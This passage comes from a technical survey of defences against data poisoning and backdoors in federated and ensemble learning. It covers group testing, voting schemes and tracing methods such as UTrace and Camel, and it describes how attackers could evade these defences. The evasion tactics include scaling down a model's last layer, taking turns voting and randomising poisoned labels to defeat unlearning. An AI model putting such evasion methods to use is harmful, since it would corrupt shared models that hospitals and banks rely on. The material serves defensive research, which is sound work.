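The decoder goes through the participants one by one and tracks which groups those seen so far could have contaminated. With eight groups it has to track 256 combinations, and with 12 it has to track 4,096. Each additional group doubles the number, so the exact method suits dozens of participants rather than thousands.

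The server estimates the number of corrupted participants from how many groups look clean, then applies one of two rules. The count rule drops that many participants, starting with the most suspicious. The threshold rule drops everyone above a set level of suspicion, which removes more corrupted participants but also more honest ones.

FedGT needs no secure predictions because the server tests the group models in plaintext. Testing also adds little communication, with the testing round using about twice the traffic of an ordinary round.

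### How well it worked

Xhemrishi and colleagues used three image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ISIC2019, a collection of skin photographs. They divided the skin photographs by the equipment used to take them, so the participants' data differed considerably. In the targeted attacks, corrupted participants relabelled 1s as 7s, horses as deer, or melanomas as harmless moles. The table shows how often the final model made the mistake the attacker wanted.

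| Task | Corrupted, out of 15 | No defence | Geometric median | FedGT, count rule | FedGT, threshold rule | All corrupted removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 17.6% | 11.1% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 38.4% | 25.2% | 18.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| ISIC2019 | 2 | 26.7% | 24.7% | 18.8% | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| ISIC2019 | 4 | 34.1% | 31.3% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 20.2% |

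The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, so a few extreme updates cannot move it far. The server can compute it under secure aggregation, but this takes three times the usual traffic in every round and does not identify the corrupted owners.

On the skin photographs, FedGT did slightly better than removing exactly the corrupted participants, because it sometimes also removed two honest participants whose very unusual data pushed the model towards certain labels. This lowered the attacker's success rate, but a filter is supposed to keep honest participants.

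Against the same attacks, Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one, performed very poorly on CIFAR-10 and only a little better than the geometric median on ISIC2019. It was the best defence on MNIST when three or more participants were corrupted, but the attack had little effect there. Xhemrishi and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the true number of corrupted participants, which a real server would not know.

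FedGT's lead was smaller when the attackers shifted all their labels by one to lower the model's overall accuracy. Such updates stand out, so the geometric median handles them well, and on CIFAR-10 with five corrupted participants it beat both of FedGT's rules. Multi-Krum did very well with up to four corrupted participants but much worse with five. In a larger test with six corrupted participants out of 30, FedGT's threshold rule came close to perfect removal against the targeted attack.

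The threshold rule also discards useful data. With five corrupted participants on CIFAR-10, the model's overall accuracy was 76.5% with the rule and 78.1% with no defence. With four corrupted participants on the skin photographs, it was 56.2% with the rule and 61.5% with no defence.

### Too few groups to identify the culprits

FedGT protects the model much better than it identifies culprits. Xhemrishi and colleagues calculated the threshold rule's expected errors for tests that are wrong 5% of the time. They report the average of two error rates, each a share of all 15 participants. Converted into numbers of people wrongly dropped or wrongly kept, the results look like this:

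| Corrupted, out of 15 | Misjudged by the threshold rule | Misjudged if nobody is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 |

With four or five corrupted participants, the rule makes about as many mistakes as doing nothing. It still helps, because most of its mistakes are honest participants being dropped, and federated learning usually works without a few of them. The same error rate would be unacceptable if each dropped participant were accused of sabotage.

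More accurate tests would barely change this. All five figures stayed the same when the assumed error rate fell from 5% to 1%, because eight tests have only 256 possible outcomes, too few to distinguish the 455 ways to pick three corrupted participants out of 15 or the 3,003 ways to pick five.

In the experiments with targeted attacks, the count rule misjudged about 2.5 of the 15 participants on average, and the threshold rule misjudged between three and six, depending on the dataset. The individual group tests were wrong 5% of the time on MNIST, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on the skin photographs. Some of the results counted as errors on the skin photographs came from groups that did badly because an honest member had unusual data.

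The test also favoured the defence. In the targeted attacks, the server measured accuracy only on the class under attack. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest monitoring every class to find the attacked one, but with 100 examples and ten classes, the server would have only about ten examples per class. They did not test backdoors with a trigger. A group containing a well-made backdoor would score normally on the server's clean examples, just as a single backdoored model does in SafeNet's filter.

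### Larger groups hide more and reveal less

The server learns less about any one participant when the groups are larger, but overlap between groups weakens this protection because the server can add and subtract the group sums. In the example with six owners, adding the sums for groups 1 and 3 and subtracting those for groups 2 and 4 leaves 2B − 2E. The server therefore learns the difference between two owners' models, even though each group has three members. If E colludes with the server, the server can work out B's model.

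Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the protection equals that of secure aggregation among r participants, where r is the smallest number of models left in any such combination. They keep r high by choosing matrices from the theory of error-correcting codes. For eight groups of four, r is 4.

Large groups make corrupted participants harder to identify because almost every group contains at least one. If every group is contaminated, a test has no clean group to compare with, and FedGT's clustering will treat the least contaminated groups as clean. Xhemrishi and colleagues compared three ways of grouping 15 participants. The last two columns of the table come from simple counting, assuming three corrupted participants placed at random.

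| Groups | Members per group | Smallest mixture the server can isolate | Chance that a group is clean | Clean groups on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 36% | 2.9 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 18% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8% | 0.3 |

As one would expect, the trained model's accuracy fell with each increase in group size. In a test with 31 participants, six of them corrupted, in ten groups of 12, FedGT beat having no defence but fell clearly short of perfect removal. This was because, on average, only 0.4 of the ten groups would have been free of corrupted participants, so most runs probably had no clean group to find.

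### Testing in every round

The server gets only eight results per round, but training has many rounds. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) repeats FedGT's tests with new groups in each round and combines them with Quality Inference (QI), an older method that scores participants by how much they contribute.

QI was designed for systems in which randomly selected participants take part in each round. If a round improves the model more than the previous one did, its participants gain a point and those of the previous round lose one. If a round makes the model worse, its participants lose a point. Over time, the scores separate good participants from bad ones without the server seeing any individual update. *Detect & Score* applies the same rules to FedGT's groups, comparing each group with the others in its round and with those in the rounds before and after.

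The next table gives the results after 20 rounds with five of 15 participants corrupted. The F1 score combines the share of corrupted participants caught with the share of accusations that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The last column shows results for a method that compares each participant's update with the average, so it needs access to individual updates that secure aggregation would hide.

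| Data | FedGT, one round | FedGT, every round | QI, every round | Individual updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, evenly spread | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| ISIC2019, uneven | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

On uneven data, QI's crude point system did far better than FedGT's decoder. QI also ranked contributions better. In the ranking tests, each participant had a different share of wrong labels, from 6% to 94%, so the true order of quality was known. QI's ranking had a correlation with that order of 0.94 on evenly spread CIFAR-10 data, 0.79 on uneven CIFAR-10 data and 0.68 on the skin photographs, compared with 0.76, 0.43 and 0.30 for FedGT. All of these experiments used an attack on overall accuracy, which is the easiest kind to notice.

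Repeated testing creates a privacy problem that *Detect & Score* does not solve. Late in training, a participant's model hardly changes from one round to the next, so two rounds with different groups of this kind give the server 16 sums of nearly the same models. That could be enough to solve approximately for each of the 15 models.

### Group tests on separately trained models

FedGT and QI both test averages of models that started the round from the same shared model. In an ensemble like SafeNet, the models may not share a starting point, and their average can then be useless even if every model is good. For example, the small network from the previous section, with weights (1, −1, 3, 5), computes the same function after its hidden nodes are swapped, which gives weights (−1, 1, 5, 3). The average of the two is (0, 0, 4, 4), which returns zero for every input. Groups of honest owners would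 therefore fail the test, and the decoder would have no passing groups to use.

Averaging the models in a group works for logistic regression, and for networks that share every layer except the last. The averaged model's scores equal the averages of its members' scores, so one secure prediction per example tests the whole group. Testing eight groups instead of 15 owners would cut the number of predictions by almost half.

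Merging would save little in these cases. SafeNet's filter can test 20 logistic regression models in about half a second. With a shared ResNet-50, almost all the work is in the shared part, so merging some of the last layers would make no noticeable difference. The saving would matter mainly if the owners ran the shared part themselves, in the clear, because the last layers would then be most of the remaining work.

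Averaging gives a corrupted owner a new way to cheat. The owner can scale down its model's last layer, which leaves the model's votes unchanged but makes it contribute almost nothing to the group's average. The group then passes the test, and the corrupted model keeps its full vote in the ensemble. To prevent this, the servers would again have to rescale the last layers to equal length before averaging.

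The servers could also reveal the group averages, as FedGT does, and then test them without secure predictions. But an average of four compatible models is a working model, and owners who chose SafeNet to keep their models secret may not want to reveal it.

If the models cannot be averaged, the servers could test a group by the majority vote of its members. This saves no computation over the ordinary filter, because the servers still have to run every model on every example. It also makes corrupted models harder to detect. Suppose the validation set included some examples with the attacker's trigger, and that honest models get 95% of these right while the backdoored one gets them all wrong. The gap in accuracy is then 95 points if the models are tested separately. With majority voting, a group of three honest models scores 99% and a group with one backdoored member scores 90%, because the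 two honest members usually outvote it. Detecting this gap, which is about ten times smaller, takes about a hundred times as many examples.

SafeNet keeps each model's accuracy, and whether it passed the filter, secret-shared, so groups aren't needed for privacy either. Grouping is worth considering only if the models can be averaged and the owners expect very few of their members to be corrupted.

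### Training on groups and letting them vote

Training can also use groups of owners. Each model in the ensemble learns from the data of several owners, which should make it more accurate than a model trained on one owner's data. The models then vote, without any attempt to identify the corrupted owners.

The simplest version uses groups that do not overlap, like the parts in Levine and Feizi's method. A corrupted owner then spoils only its own group's model. Even if all the clean models agree, there must be at least 2t + 1 models in total for them to outvote t spoiled ones. Qiao, Bai and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning* that each model can therefore learn from at most 1/(2t + 1) of the data, or a seventh if there are three corrupted owners.

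Cao and colleagues, whose method Chaudhari and colleagues compare with their own, let the groups overlap and train one model for every possible set of k owners. With k = 1 the certificate is the same as SafeNet's. Larger sets give each model more data, but each corrupted owner then reaches more models. For 100 owners, the numbers are:

| Owners per model (k) | Possible models | Models spoiled by 10 corrupted owners | Most corrupted owners a unanimous vote can survive |
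|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 49 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 19% | 29 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 35% | 15 |

Running almost four million models for every query is impractical, so Chaudhari and colleagues limited the ensemble of Cao and colleagues to 100 models. Answering a query then took about as long as in SafeNet. They used EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 100 writers as the owners, and trained each group's model by federated learning. When many owners were corrupted, SafeNet kept a higher certified accuracy, which is the share of test images with a correct answer that a given number of corrupted owners could not change.

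The comparison is fair when the number of queries is limited, but it doesn't test the full method with all its models. The result is also consistent with the table. Among 100 models with four owners each, an average owner takes part in four models, so corrupting one owner typically spoils four votes instead of one.

In SafeNet's EMNIST experiment, each local model was trained on a single writer's data, which are a poor basis for a model. The local models averaged only 54% accuracy, but the vote of all 100 reached 79%, the largest gain from voting in any of SafeNet's experiments. Weak models can do well together when their weaknesses differ, so there was less to gain from pooling the data before training.

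Jia and colleagues (2020) draw the groups at random, which keeps the number of models manageable. Their guarantee is probabilistic, because an unlucky draw can put a corrupted owner's data into many models.

### Getting more out of the data

Qiao and colleagues describe each of these schemes with a matrix of ones and zeros, the same kind used in group testing. It has a row for each model and a column for each owner, and a 1 means that the model learns from that owner's data. SafeNet's matrix has ones only on the diagonal, and the matrix for disjoint groups has a single 1 in each column.

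The matrix suggests a way past the limit of 1/(2t + 1). Suppose that six owners form three pairs, and that each of three models leaves out a different pair:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If A is corrupted and triggers its backdoor, models 1 and 2 give the wrong answer and model 3 gives the right one, so a majority vote would fail. But any single corrupted owner corrupts exactly two of the three models, so when the vote splits two to one, the minority must be right. Each model learns from two thirds of the data, twice as much as a majority vote would allow.

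This reasoning assumes that the backdoor works in every model trained on the corrupted owner's data, whatever the other data are, and that all the spoiled models give the same wrong answer. It also assumes that clean models rarely make mistakes. If no owner is corrupted and model 3 makes a mistake, the simple rule picks the wrong answer.

An attacker could exploit the first assumption by planting a weaker backdoor. If A's backdoor works in model 1 but not in model 2, the vote is two to one for the right answer. The rule then chooses the minority answer and is wrong, whereas an ordinary majority vote would have been correct.

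Qiao and colleagues prove how many models such a scheme needs. For every possible set of t corrupted owners, at least one model must have learned from none of them. Each model therefore has to leave out at least t of the m owners, so it can use at most a share of 1 − t/m of the data. Getting close to that limit takes a great many models. If the owners form t + r equal blocks and each model learns from r of them, the scheme needs one model for each way of choosing the r blocks:

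| Corrupted owners (t) | Share of data per model | Models needed | Largest share with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 3 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 6 | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 45 | 20% |
| 4 | 33% | 15 | 11% |
| 5 | 50% | 252 | 9% |
| 10 | 50% | 184,756 | 5% |

The number of models depends on t and on the share of data, not on the total number of owners. Two corrupted owners among 1,000 require no more models than two among 12. But if the number of corrupted owners grows with the total, the number of models grows exponentially, and Qiao and colleagues conclude that no scalable solution exists.

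They tested their matrices on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 12 owners, of whom up to three planted a backdoor triggered by a small patch of pixels. They replaced the simple minority rule with a decoder that accounts for how often each model confuses one class with another. The new matrices gave higher accuracy than disjoint groups, especially when the owners' data were uneven. They also did better than random groups, particularly when each model used half the data. Without an attack, accuracy dropped slightly because the decoder sometimes mistook ordinary errors for a backdoor.

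The six-model scheme was designed to handle two corrupted owners but reliably stopped only one. Two corrupted owners can spoil five of the six models, and the resulting five-to-one vote looks the same as a vote in which one model made an ordinary error.

### What joint training costs under encryption

Owners can no longer train a model locally if it learns from several owners' records, so they need MPC or federated learning. Based on SafeNet's four-server timings on Fashion-MNIST, training six models for ten epochs, each on half the data, would take about 11.6 hours, compared with six minutes for the filter.

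Six models need fewer secure predictions per query than ten models, one for each owner. At 5.9 milliseconds per prediction, this saving would make up for the extra training after about 1.8 million queries. The banks that screen a million payments a day would reach that point in two days, if the decoder takes little computation. A group with few queries would never reach it, and would have to retrain all the models whenever the owners' data changed.

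Some matrices can also be used to identify the corrupted owners. If no two sets of up to t owners would spoil exactly the same models, the pattern of wrong votes shows which owners are corrupted, just as the failed groups do in a group test. Qiao and colleagues tried this with 16 owners and evenly spread data. With a matrix designed for one corrupted owner, they identified that owner almost every time. With one designed for two, they identified an average of 1.99 of the two on MNIST and 1.72 on CIFAR-10, where they also wrongly flagged an average of 0.26 honest owners per attack. When two owners were corrupted but the matrix was designed for one, they wrongly flagged an honest owner in about seven out of ten cases on MNIST.

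## Tracing an attack to its owners after it appears

A filter has to look for poisoned models without knowing what the attacker wants. After an attack has worked, the owners have the input that the joint model got wrong, and if the attack was a backdoor, that input contains the trigger. They can then try to find out whose data caused that error, instead of checking whether anyone's data looks suspicious.

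The drawback is that tracing can begin only after a wrong answer has harmed someone and been noticed. In the bank example, the fraudulent payment has already gone through by the time an investigator asks why the model approved it. The investigator also can't be sure that anyone attacked the model, because every model makes some mistakes without being attacked.

Two systems, Camel and UTrace, trace attacks inside MPC. Both work on a single model trained on everyone's data, not on an ensemble.

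### Removing one owner at a time

Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*, set out to trace a model's failures back to the responsible owner. Their method, Camel, removes each owner's data from the model in turn and checks whether the error disappears. Retraining from scratch without each of ten owners would take ten full training runs, so Camel uses a shortcut called approximate unlearning. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, give the steps:

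1. The servers make a copy of the finished model for each owner.
2. They replace the labels on that owner's records with equal probabilities for every class, which is what a model returns when it has no idea.
3. They train the copy for a few more epochs, so that it loses what it learned from those records.
4. They run the copy on the reported input and measure its loss for the wrong answer. A high loss means that the copy no longer tends to give that answer.
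5. They compare the losses of all the copies and flag the owners whose loss lies far from the median.

The first three steps don't depend on the reported input, so the servers can do them in advance. A trace then needs only one secure prediction per owner.

### When two owners hold the same poison

Suppose that owners A and B each add the same 100 poisoned payments to their files, and that the other eight owners are honest. If the servers retrain the model without A, it still learns the backdoor from B's copies, and vice versa. Removing an honest owner doesn't get rid of the backdoor either. All ten retrained models approve the fraudulent payment, so the servers can't distinguish A and B from the honest owners this way.

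Rose and colleagues prove that this is a general weakness of exact retraining. If a share α of the training data is clean, the model's total loss is

α × (loss on clean data) + (1 − α) × (loss on poisoned data).

A large network can usually fit both kinds of data as well as possible, because it can treat inputs with the trigger separately. Such a network minimises the total for every α between 0 and 1. Removing one of two copies of the poison only changes α, so the same backdoored networks remain optimal.

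Approximate unlearning is less vulnerable, because the relabelled copies of A's records contradict B's. By the formula of Rose and colleagues for triggers that never appear in clean data, the probability p that the model gives to the wrong answer changes to

p + f(1/C − p),

where f is the share of the poison that belongs to the removed owner and C is the number of classes. With ten classes and p = 1, unlearning a lone attacker's data lowers the probability to 10%. If two owners share the poison equally, unlearning one of them lowers it to 55%, and with four owners it stays at 77.5%. Unlearning an honest owner leaves it at 100%. The corrupted owners therefore still stand out, but less clearly the more of them there are.

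An attacker who knows the method can shrink the difference further. Rose and colleagues gave many of the poisoned images random labels, so that the model assigned nearly equal probabilities to all classes on triggered inputs, with the attacker's class only slightly ahead. Unlearning then changes very little, because it also pushes the probabilities toward equality. On CIFAR-10 with ten owners, the method identified a lone corrupted owner only 22% of the time.

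The servers could remove owners in pairs or larger groups instead. Ten owners form 45 pairs and 210 groups of four, and each group would need its own copy of the model and its own round of extra training.

### Comparing gradients

UTrace doesn't remove anyone's data. It looks for training examples that pushed the model towards the wrong answer while it was learning.

An example's gradient is a list of numbers that gives the direction of parameter change in which the model's loss on that example rises fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. If a training example's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the reported input with its wrong label, each training step on that example also taught the model the wrong answer. UTrace measures how closely the two gradients align by their cosine similarity.

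For a training example z and a reported input z*, the score is

I(z, z*) = Σₜ ηₜ (gₜ(z) · gₜ(z*)) / (|gₜ(z)| |gₜ(z*)|),

where the sum runs over checkpoints saved during training, gₜ is the gradient at checkpoint t, and ηₜ is the learning rate, the size of the training steps at that point. For a given set of checkpoints, the score of A's poisoned example doesn't depend on whether B holds a copy. Both copies get the same high score, so UTrace avoids the problem of exact retraining.

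An owner's score is the average of its k highest example scores, because a plain average over all its examples would hide a small amount of poison. If an owner has 5,000 images, of which 50 are poisoned and score 0.9 each while the rest average zero, the plain average is only 0.009, but the average of the top 32 is 0.9.

Tracing starts during training, when the servers run every record through the model at each checkpoint and store its gradient in secret-shared form. If a client later reports a wrong answer, the servers compute that input's gradient at the same checkpoints, score the owners, and either rank them or flag those above a threshold. Owners can delete their data after training because the trace needs only the stored gradients.

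Storing complete gradients would be impractical. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and ResNet-18, the network in the experiments, has about 11 million parameters, so 50 checkpoints would require storing more than 27 trillion numbers. Rose and colleagues keep only the last layer's gradient for each image, about 5,000 numbers, and shrink it to 64 with a random projection like the one in HOLMES, which leaves 160 million numbers in total. They draw a new projection at each checkpoint so that a single bad projection cannot ruin the whole trace.

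The division in each cosine similarity is the remaining difficulty. To limit the number of divisions, the servers first rank each owner's examples by the dot products gₜ(z) · gₜ(z*), then compute exact cosine similarities only for the top 512. To avoid revealing which examples they kept, they sort all the examples under encryption, moving the numbers needed for the cosine similarities along with each example.

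### How many corrupted owners UTrace caught

Rose and colleagues tested four existing attacks on CIFAR-10 with ten owners:

- BadNets puts a trigger on 2,500 images and changes their labels.
- The subpopulation attack mislabels 1,000 images that resemble the targets.
- Witches' Brew makes barely visible changes to 500 images and keeps their correct labels, in order to change the model's answer on one chosen picture.
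- Sleeper Agent uses the same approach to plant a backdoor.

They set the thresholds on models without poison, so that only 0.1% of honest owners would be accused over an ordinary mistake. The table shows the share of corrupted owners caught.

| Attack | Method | 1 corrupted | 2 corrupted | 3 corrupted | 4 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | UTrace | 100% | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| BadNets | Unlearning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
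| Subpopulation | UTrace | 72% | 63% | 47% | 24% |
| Subpopulation | Unlearning | 92% | 55% | 20% | 2% |
| Witches' Brew | UTrace | 50% | 19% | 1% | 0% |
| Witches' Brew | Unlearning | 25% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | UTrace | 35% | 26% | 16% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | Unlearning | 79% | 47% | 23% | 9% |

Against BadNets, unlearning identified slightly more corrupted owners than UTrace but wrongly flagged many more honest ones. With one corrupted owner and nine honest ones, unlearning flagged 2.5% of the honest owners, or about one false flag every four or five traces. UTrace flagged 0.02%, or about one every 550 traces.

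UTrace was far better against the attacks designed to defeat unlearning. When the poisoned images had random labels, it caught 99% of lone corrupted owners and 95% of the owners in groups of four. It also did well on some text and malware tasks. When four owners planted a backdoor in malware data, UTrace caught 98% of them, while unlearning caught 6%. But it caught only a third of lone attackers when another malware backdoor used a random set of features as its trigger.

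In every Witches' Brew trial with four corrupted owners, the highest-scoring owner was corrupted, while a random guess would be right 40% of the time. The result was still 0% because the scores were too low to pass a threshold strict enough for accusations. An investigator who only wanted to know whose records to examine first could still have used the ranking.

The best choice of k also depends on the attack. With four corrupted owners, raising k from 32 to 64 cut the share caught under BadNets from nearly 100% to below 40%, whereas the best value for the subpopulation attack was 256. Rose and colleagues explain that a large k includes too many harmless examples. But each of the four BadNets owners held about 625 poisoned images, enough to fill the top 64, so probably only a small part of them scored highly. An operator who doesn't know the type of attack has no good way to choose k in advance.

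The timing of the checkpoints is another weakness, because the attack has to show up in them. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the learning rate fell tenfold after epoch 10 of 30 and again twice later. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced, the first ten epochs supplied about 90% of the weight in each score, so an attack that the model learned late would barely affect the score. Rose and colleagues also suspect that an attacker could train the network's earlier layers to cause the error only indirectly, so that the poisoned gradients no longer line up with it.

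### What a trace costs

The table shows the measured resource use for CIFAR-10. The servers do the preparation once for each model, which adds to the resources used for training.

| | UTrace | Camel |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, semi-honest security | 374 h | 696 h |
| Preparation, malicious security | 1,372 h | 2,734 h |
| One trace, local network, malicious security | 187–217 s | 27 s |
| One trace, wide-area network, malicious security | 6.2 h | 73 min |

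Preparation takes 57 days for UTrace with malicious security and 114 days for Camel. Both methods go through the 50,000 images about 50 times, UTrace once per checkpoint and Camel five times for each of ten owners. UTrace is about twice as fast because it needs only the last layer's gradient and can skip most of the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to change each layer. Camel's preparation time also grows with the number of owners, while UTrace's depends only on the total number of records.

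Camel is faster at the trace itself because it runs the reported input through ten models, one per owner, while UTrace runs it through 50 checkpoints. Those 50 runs take UTrace 137 seconds on the local network. The preliminary selection of 512 examples seems to save only about 30 seconds, and it missed the poison in the text experiments, so Rose and colleagues had to leave it out there.

Six hours is a long time for one trace, but a group of banks that investigates a few suspected attacks a year could tolerate it. The weeks of preparation are a bigger obstacle, particularly for owners who retrain their model every month.

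### Honest owners who look guilty

In these experiments, each owner had almost the same mix of classes. If an honest owner holds unusually many records from the attacker's target class, training on those records also pushes the model towards that class, so the owner looks responsible for the attack.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives each participant two scores. The first estimates how much the participant's updates reduced the loss for the wrong answer on the reported input. The second estimates the same for a random input that has that answer as its label. A corrupted participant has a high first score and a low second one, because its poison works only on the attacker's inputs. An honest participant with many records of that class scores high on both.

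Their system, FLForensics, groups participants with similar scores and keeps the groups whose average first score is positive. It then divides each group's total second score by its total first score and flags the groups whose ratio is at or below the overall ratio. Suppose a corrupted participant has a first score of 8 and a second score of 1, and an honest participant with many records of the class has scores of 6 and 7. If each forms its own group, the overall ratio is (1 + 7)/(8 + 6), or 0.57. The corrupted participant's ratio is 0.125 and the honest one's is 1.17, so the method flags only the corrupted one.

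Because the overall ratio is an average of the groups' ratios, at least one group is always at or below it. So tracing an ordinary mistake would usually lead to an accusation too, unless somebody first checks whether the mistake came from an attack. Jia and colleagues show that an adapted version of their method, FLForensics, can make this check. But FLForensics needs each participant's individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide from the server.

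### Holding owners to what they submitted

An audit may happen months after training, and if it needs the training data again, as many do, a corrupted owner could hand in a clean version of its file. A client could also invent a wrong prediction to incriminate an owner, but Rose and colleagues assume that clients report honestly.

Lycklama, Viand and colleagues built a system called Arc to rule out both kinds of cheating. It ties training, prediction and audit together with commitments, the sealed copies that HOLMES also uses:

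1. Before training, each owner commits to its records, and the servers check that the records it shared match the commitment.
2. After training, the servers commit to the finished model and sign the complete list of commitments. Every owner signs it as well.
3. With each prediction, the client receives a receipt that links its input and the answer to that model and those records.
4. For an audit, the client presents the receipt, and everyone shares their inputs again. The servers compare each input with its commitment and can name anyone whose input doesn't match.

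The servers can also identify a party that aborts the audit. Otherwise, a corrupted owner could block every investigation without consequences.

Checking a commitment inside MPC is usually slow because the servers have to recompute a cryptographic hash of the whole dataset. Arc instead uses a random fingerprint like the one in HOLMES. The servers can compute this fingerprint on their shares without exchanging messages, and the owner then proves that the records it committed to have the same fingerprint.

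With three semi-honest servers on a local network, training a model on CIFAR-10 took 15.2 hours, and Arc's checks added 4.2 minutes. Hashing would have added 9.8 hours. A client's receipt is 720 bytes, regardless of the size of the model or the training data. For predictions, the checks took at least ten times as long as the prediction itself, but the servers can check a model once and keep the verified shares for later queries.

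A corrupted owner can still commit to a poisoned file, but it cannot remove the poison afterwards, so a later trace examines the same records the model was trained on.

### Tracing by votes in an ensemble

Neither Camel nor UTrace fits an ensemble like SafeNet directly. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a paper on backdoored coding assistants, points out that methods for tracing participants in federated learning typically assume that someone stored gradients during training. SafeNet's owners train on their own machines, so the servers have no gradients to store.

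The servers can find which owners' models gave the wrong answer by running one secure prediction per model on the reported input. This needs no preparation, and at SafeNet's speed on Fashion-MNIST, ten predictions take about 0.06 seconds. If the servers have kept the shares of the original votes, they don't need to repeat the predictions.

An ensemble also makes Camel's test exact, because the servers can remove an owner's influence completely by leaving out its vote. But the test can still miss the owners responsible, because a wrong answer that won by seven votes to three still wins without any one of the seven. The individual votes are more informative than the result with one vote left out.

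However, the votes alone don't show which owners are corrupted. Suppose two of ten owners are corrupted, a question has two possible answers, and each honest model independently errs 20% of the time. The wrong answer needs six votes to win, so at least four honest models must vote for it along with the two corrupted ones. When it wins, an average of 4.2 honest models have voted for it. The first incident therefore produces about six suspects, two thirds of whom are honest.

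The selection of cases causes this. Honest models err on 20% of all inputs but on 53% of those where the ensemble fails, since it fails only when many of them err together. Further incidents narrow the list, provided that the corrupted models vote for the wrong answer every time:

| Incidents | Honest owners whose models were wrong every time, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 |
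| 10 | 0.01 |

Ten incidents may take a long time to accumulate, because the owners get less evidence when the vote protects them better. With these numbers, the attack succeeds on only 5.6% of the inputs where the attacker tries it, so ten successes would take nearly 180 attempts.

Failed attempts can supply the missing evidence if the owners recognise the trigger. If the first incident points to a certain reference code, the servers can look up the votes on earlier payments with that code, including those that the ensemble classified correctly. Honest models misclassify only about 20% of these payments, so after five of them the expected number of honest owners whose models misclassified all five is below 0.003.

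The investigators could also create test cases by running every model on 20 ordinary payments, with and without the code, and counting how often each model's vote changes. With ten owners, this takes 400 secure predictions, or a little over two seconds at SafeNet's speed. A backdoored model should change its vote almost every time and a clean one hardly ever. None of the work described here tested this on an ensemble, but it looks like the most promising use of a known trigger.

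A targeted attack gives the servers less evidence, because it has no trigger that they could add to other inputs. The attacker will also tend to pick inputs on which the honest models already disagree, so it is not unusual for an honest model to vote wrongly. Rose and colleagues likewise suggest that it may take several incidents to trace attacks such as Witches' Brew more reliably.

Corrupted owners can make tracing harder by taking turns voting for the wrong answer. If four of them cooperate and only two or three vote for it in each case, none is wrong every time. This weakens the attack, because an honest model's mistake has to replace each vote they withhold.

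The servers could keep the tally private. For each incident, they would add a secret-shared 1 to the count of every owner whose model voted for the wrong answer. At the end, they would compare each count with a limit and reveal only the owners above it. This takes one addition per owner per incident and one comparison per owner.

Once the owners agree on a suspect, the servers can provisionally drop its model from the vote immediately, whereas a jointly trained model would need retraining or unlearning. The servers can easily restore the model if the suspect turns out to be innocent. To determine that, the owners would have to find out how the suspect trained its model. Arc lets an owner who trains in the clear attach a cryptographic proof that its model came from the records it committed to.

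## Why corrupted owners are hard to tell from honest ones

If secure predictions took no time, the servers could test every model on millions of examples and measure its accuracy almost exactly. Even then, they would have to decide whether a model that stands out comes from an attacker or from an honest owner with unusual records, and they would miss any attacker whose model doesn't stand out.

### Honest owners with different data

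Chaudhari and colleagues tested how SafeNet performs when the owners hold different kinds of records. They split the Fashion-MNIST pictures among ten owners and drew each owner's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a common way to generate random proportions. Its parameter α controls how alike the owners are. The second column of the table gives the chance that two random pictures from one owner belong to the same class, calculated from the distribution's formula for ten equally common classes.

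| α | Chance of the same class | SafeNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | Owners have almost the same mix |
| 10 | 18% | Setting used in the main experiments |
| 1 | 55% | Less accurate, but still reasonably robust |
| 0.1 | 92% | The defence breaks down |

The last row is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the models averaged only 17% on the validation set and Chaudhari and colleagues advised against using the ensemble. An owner who holds almost nothing but shirts trains a model that labels nearly everything a shirt, so it is right on a tenth of a balanced test. Voting cannot fix this, because when each owner's data covers a different class, a picture of a shirt gets one informed vote and nine uninformed ones, and an attacker needs very few votes to change the answer.

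Owners can at least tell that something is wrong from an average of 17%, but they have no such sign when nine owners are alike and one is different. Suppose that nine general hospitals and a children's hospital build an ensemble for a question with two possible answers. The general hospitals' models are right on 90% of adults and 55% of children. The children's hospital's model is right on 95% of children and 55% of adults. If each hospital supplies a tenth of the validation set, and only the children's hospital supplies children, each general model scores 86.5% and the children's model scores 59%, so a threshold of 0.6 removes the children's model.

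If the models' errors are independent and a coin toss settles ties, all ten models together are right on 72% of children. Removing the children's hospital lowers this to 62%, while accuracy on adults stays above 99%. If a tenth of the patients are children, overall accuracy drops by about one percentage point. Nearly all of the added errors affect sick children, and a consortium that monitors only overall accuracy may never notice.

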